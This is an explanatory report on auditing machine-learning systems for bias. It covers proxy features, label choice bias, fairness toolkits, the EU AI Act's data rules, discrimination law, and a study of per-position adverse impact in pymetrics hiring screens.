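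A simpler option is to examine what kinds of text the training data contain. Deas and colleagues found that about 12% of the flagged documents in C4 contained sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in hip-hop lyrics. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that online parodies of the dialect are one source of the prejudice they measured. If so, adding more text flagged by a dialect classifier could make that prejudice worse.

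These counts describe the data but do not show how it affects a model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity bias from human preference ratings to the image reward models trained on them. If an auditor finds the same bias in the ratings and in the reward model, the ratings are a likely source. But reward models usually start from a model that has already learned from web data, and the bias could have come from that data instead. To find out which is the source, the auditor would have to retrain the reward model on different ratings and see whether the bias changed.

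## What software toolkits and legal rules check

Most of the tests described so far come from research projects, but an organisation checking its own model is more likely to start with a ready-made toolkit. Four well-known toolkits are Fairlearn, an open-source project that began at Microsoft; AI Fairness 360, which began at IBM; Aequitas, from the University of Chicago; and SageMaker Clarify, part of Amazon's cloud service. They mainly calculate a statistic for each group, such as the share of people selected, and compare the results. Weerts and colleagues call this disaggregated analysis and describe it as the leading approach to fairness assessment. The table covers the toolkits' standard functions as of 2025.

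| Toolkit | Needs the protected attribute? | Screens features for proxies? | Tests proxy use? | Questions the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Yes | No, but it can remove linear correlation between features and the attribute | No | No |
| AI Fairness 360 | Yes, to compare groups | No, but it includes the repair method of Feldman and colleagues | No | No |
| Aequitas | Yes | No | No | No |
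| SageMaker Clarify | Yes, to compare groups | No | Partly: it measures each feature's influence, but not whether that influence comes from information about the group | No |

AI Fairness 360 and Clarify can also compare two groups' recorded outcomes before anyone trains a model. In the two-group example, they would report rates of 18% and 12%, but they couldn't show that need is 20% in both groups.

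An organisation can fill some of these gaps itself. It can use any machine-learning library to train a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the features. Fairlearn accepts user-written metrics and can split the results by a second variable, so a hospital could use it to compare the average number of chronic illnesses among Black and White patients in each band of scores. Obtaining a closer measure of the target outcome is harder.

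### When the toolkit treats the label as true

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model selects. A toolkit relies on the recorded label to identify who did not have the outcome.

Take the two groups of 1,000 again, with 200 people in need in each and records that capture 90% of them in A and 60% in B. Suppose a model selects 200 people from each group for extra care, of whom 150 need it and 50 don't. The model treats the groups alike, but if the records miss people at random within each group, the toolkit's results will differ:

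| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, in need and in the records | 135 | 90 |
| Selected, in need but missing from the records | 15 | 60 |
| Selected, not in need | 50 | 50 |
| False positive rate against need | 50 / 800 = 6.3% | 50 / 800 = 6.3% |
| False positive rate against records | 65 / 820 = 7.9% | 110 / 880 = 12.5% |

Measured against the records, the model seems to give more places to healthy members of group B, but the extra apparent mistakes are people who need care and have no record of it. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 can also adjust a model's decisions to equalise error rates. Here, this adjustment could take places away from group B, whose need the records already understate.

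The true positive rate would be correct here, at 75% for both groups, although it was badly wrong for the earlier model that reproduced the records perfectly. The selection rate doesn't use the label, but it would also be 20% if the model had picked people at random.

### Documenting how people made the labels

An analyst who receives only a finished dataset may not know that the records are incomplete. Dataset documentation is meant to prevent this. The best-known format, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, including how they obtained each piece of data, whether they observed it directly or inferred it, and who did the labelling.

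Ceccon and colleagues note that most prominent formats for documenting datasets are qualitative. One exception emphasises correlations between variables, which could help reveal proxy features. Written answers are more useful for assessing labels, because recorded outcomes alone can't show how many cases went unrecorded.

One sentence in such a document could reveal problems with a model's labels, even to a reader without access to the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pymetrics screened job applicants by their performance in online games. It trained a model for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive cases and random people from its own database as negative cases. The label therefore records who already has the job, and is used as a proxy for who would do it well. If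 an employer's past hiring favoured one group, the label could carry that preference into the model. Some of the people labelled negative might also have been excellent at the job.

### The European Union's rules on data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which contains the current version of the Act's data rules, requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The rules emphasize cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a fraud model determines whom officials investigate next.

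Developers also have to consider how they label data and what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This provision comes closest to requiring developers to compare the proxy label with the target outcome. A separate requirement that data be as free of errors as possible would do little about label choice bias, which can occur even when the records are accurate.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues argue that this vagueness gives developers flexibility but leaves them unsure what the law requires.

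The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date for hiring systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

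The same regulation lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Previously only developers of high-risk systems could do this. Now developers and users of any AI system or model can, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, record why they needed them, and delete them once the bias is corrected. The permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

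The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to share the data with an outside auditor. Because the data must be deleted, an organisation may have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. Sex and age are not in the EU's special categories of sensitive data, so tests for bias on those attributes face fewer restrictions.

The Commission had proposed that the processing only have to be "necessary". According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lawmakers restored the "strictly necessary" requirement. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended that change in January.

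### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

A model can satisfy the AI Act's rules on data and still break discrimination law. EU law distinguishes between indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and direct discrimination, in which someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination with a proportionate justification. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, and the victim doesn't have to prove intent.

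Most legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that using a proxy can amount to direct discrimination if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to the protected attribute and significantly influences a decision that treats the person less favourably. The first condition is a demanding form of proxy capacity, and the second is proxy use.

British courts have applied the first condition strictly. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay while a woman of the same age swam free. The courts ask whether everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected attribute. The criterion doesn't have to disadvantage everyone with that attribute, so it didn't matter that men over 65 swam free.

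The EU's top court has been somewhat broader. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs, even though other people may wear them for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts usually look for a deterministic link, not a statistical one. Judges often ask whether the person would have been treated better "but for" the protected attribute.

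An AUC for predicting the group from all the features is therefore weak evidence of direct discrimination. The group's share of the people with a particular feature value, which Sharma's test measures, is more relevant. But even a share of 100% may not be enough to show direct discrimination. Everyone born in Laos in the Adult census data was Asian or Pacific Islander, but the EU court has ruled that a country of birth can't by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. The words "husband" and "wife" themselves refer to a person's sex, and Weerts and colleagues consider their use almost certain to count as direct discrimination. Using a postcode where 80% of residents belong to one group would more probably be indirect discrimination.

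The second condition excludes proxies that are part of the background to a decision but not a reason for it. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended, and she argued that this wouldn't have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected the claim because the reason for the dismissal was the break-up, not her sex. To test a simple feature in a model, an auditor can change its value and check whether the decision changes.

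Weerts and colleagues intend their framework to identify possible discrimination, not to prove that a model doesn't discriminate. The case law is inconsistent, and nobody knows how complicated a combination of features the courts would accept as a proxy.

### Proxies in job advertising

Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has raised the problem of proxies with LinkedIn, whose tools let employers choose who sees a job advert. According to the ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the regulator's AI compliance lead, targeting adverts by attributes that seem neutral, such as current employer, education or group membership, can steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The regulator sees a risk of indirect discrimination and has made recommendations to platforms that offer such tools.

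An audit of applicants would miss this problem because it would leave out people who never saw the advert. The auditor would need to know who saw it as well as who responded.

### Hiring tools that pass their audits

US federal law prohibits hiring practices that have an unjustified disparate impact on a protected group, even if nobody intended it. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to look for proxy features or check the label for bias.

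Bommasani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, tested whether this kind of measure can hide disparities. They obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. They counted adverse impact when the impact ratio was below 0.8, the usual US rule of thumb, and the difference was statistically significant:

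z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A difference is significant if z is 1.96 or more, or −1.96 or less. The researchers then applied a stricter standard because they were testing so many positions.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
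| Recommended across all positions (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the highest rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The overall ratios would not have raised concern, and earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. The problem appeared only when the researchers tested each position separately. For example, suppose a tool recommends 60% of White applicants for each of ten equally popular positions, and 60% of Black applicants for nine of them but only 30% for the tenth. The overall impact ratio is 57% / 60% = 0.95, but the ratio for the tenth position is 0.5.

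Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a different example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). She described a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and said this was roughly what the team found. The published figures suggest that over-selection and under-selection offset each other less than in her example. Only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so the overall figures seem to have looked acceptable mainly because positions without adverse impact outnumbered those with it.

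The games contained no explicit demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Even so, the study can't establish that proxy features caused the disparities. Without a measure of how well applicants would have done the job, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the games, the label and any real differences between groups. Under US law, adverse impact can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally.

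Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers didn't impute it for the rest because they had no names for a method such as BISG. They expect they undercounted the problem, partly because they left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. But applicants who reported their race may differ from those who didn't.

Testing each position separately also makes real disparities harder to confirm, because each test includes fewer applicants. If a tool recommends 180 of 300 White applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75, but the absolute value of z is only 1.8. The position would not count as having adverse impact, even though Black applicants fared much worse. Auditors can reduce this problem by also testing similar jobs at the same employer together.

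Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. The city's guidance may conflict with this, because its example appears to combine a vendor's data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

A vendor's clean audit may not protect an employer. Bana told Dunham that the company doing the hiring bears the legal risk. Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over widely used screening software, a judge ruled that the vendor could count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

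### Federal retreat and state rules

The legal basis for these tests is now in dispute. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact claims remain enforceable. The guidance creates no new duties, but it tells companies that states and private individuals can still bring cases, and it recommends collecting data to check whether policies are fair.

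A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other attributes. In 2023, the state's insurance regulator drafted a test that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices across racial groups. If approval rates differed by a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, insurers would have to examine individual variables to find those responsible, a step that New York's hiring audits don't require.

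### When an audit should begin

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that audits often start too late. By the time an auditor compares error rates, the organisation has already chosen what to predict, and the audit may make an unequal policy look technically approved. They would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first question, an organisation would have to name its proxies and explain why they represent its real goal.

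Their main example is the care-management algorithm that predicted costs. The figures from that study support their argument more strongly than they point out. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients but 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic selection, so White patients reached the cut-off at about two-thirds the rate of Black patients. An audit based on impact ratios would have suggested a bias against White patients, even though Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A more precise impact ratio would have been just as misleading, because it doesn't account for need.

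Ceccon and colleagues argue for standard measures, such as those in their Data Bias Profile. Common measures would make it clearer to developers what to check and let outsiders compare datasets. It is also easy to write a convincing explanation for a biased choice. A hospital could have justified using cost as its label by correctly pointing out that sicker people usually cost more. Only measurement revealed that Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients.

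The early questions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. A regulator could require every organisation to state its target outcome and proxy label, then compare its scores with at least one measure that is closer to the target outcome than the proxy is. The choice of measure would depend on the decision being made.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want to add their questions to existing assessments rather than create a new regulator. The AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to consider what their data are supposed to measure. The delay until December 2027 gives the bodies writing the technical standards time to specify what evidence developers should provide.
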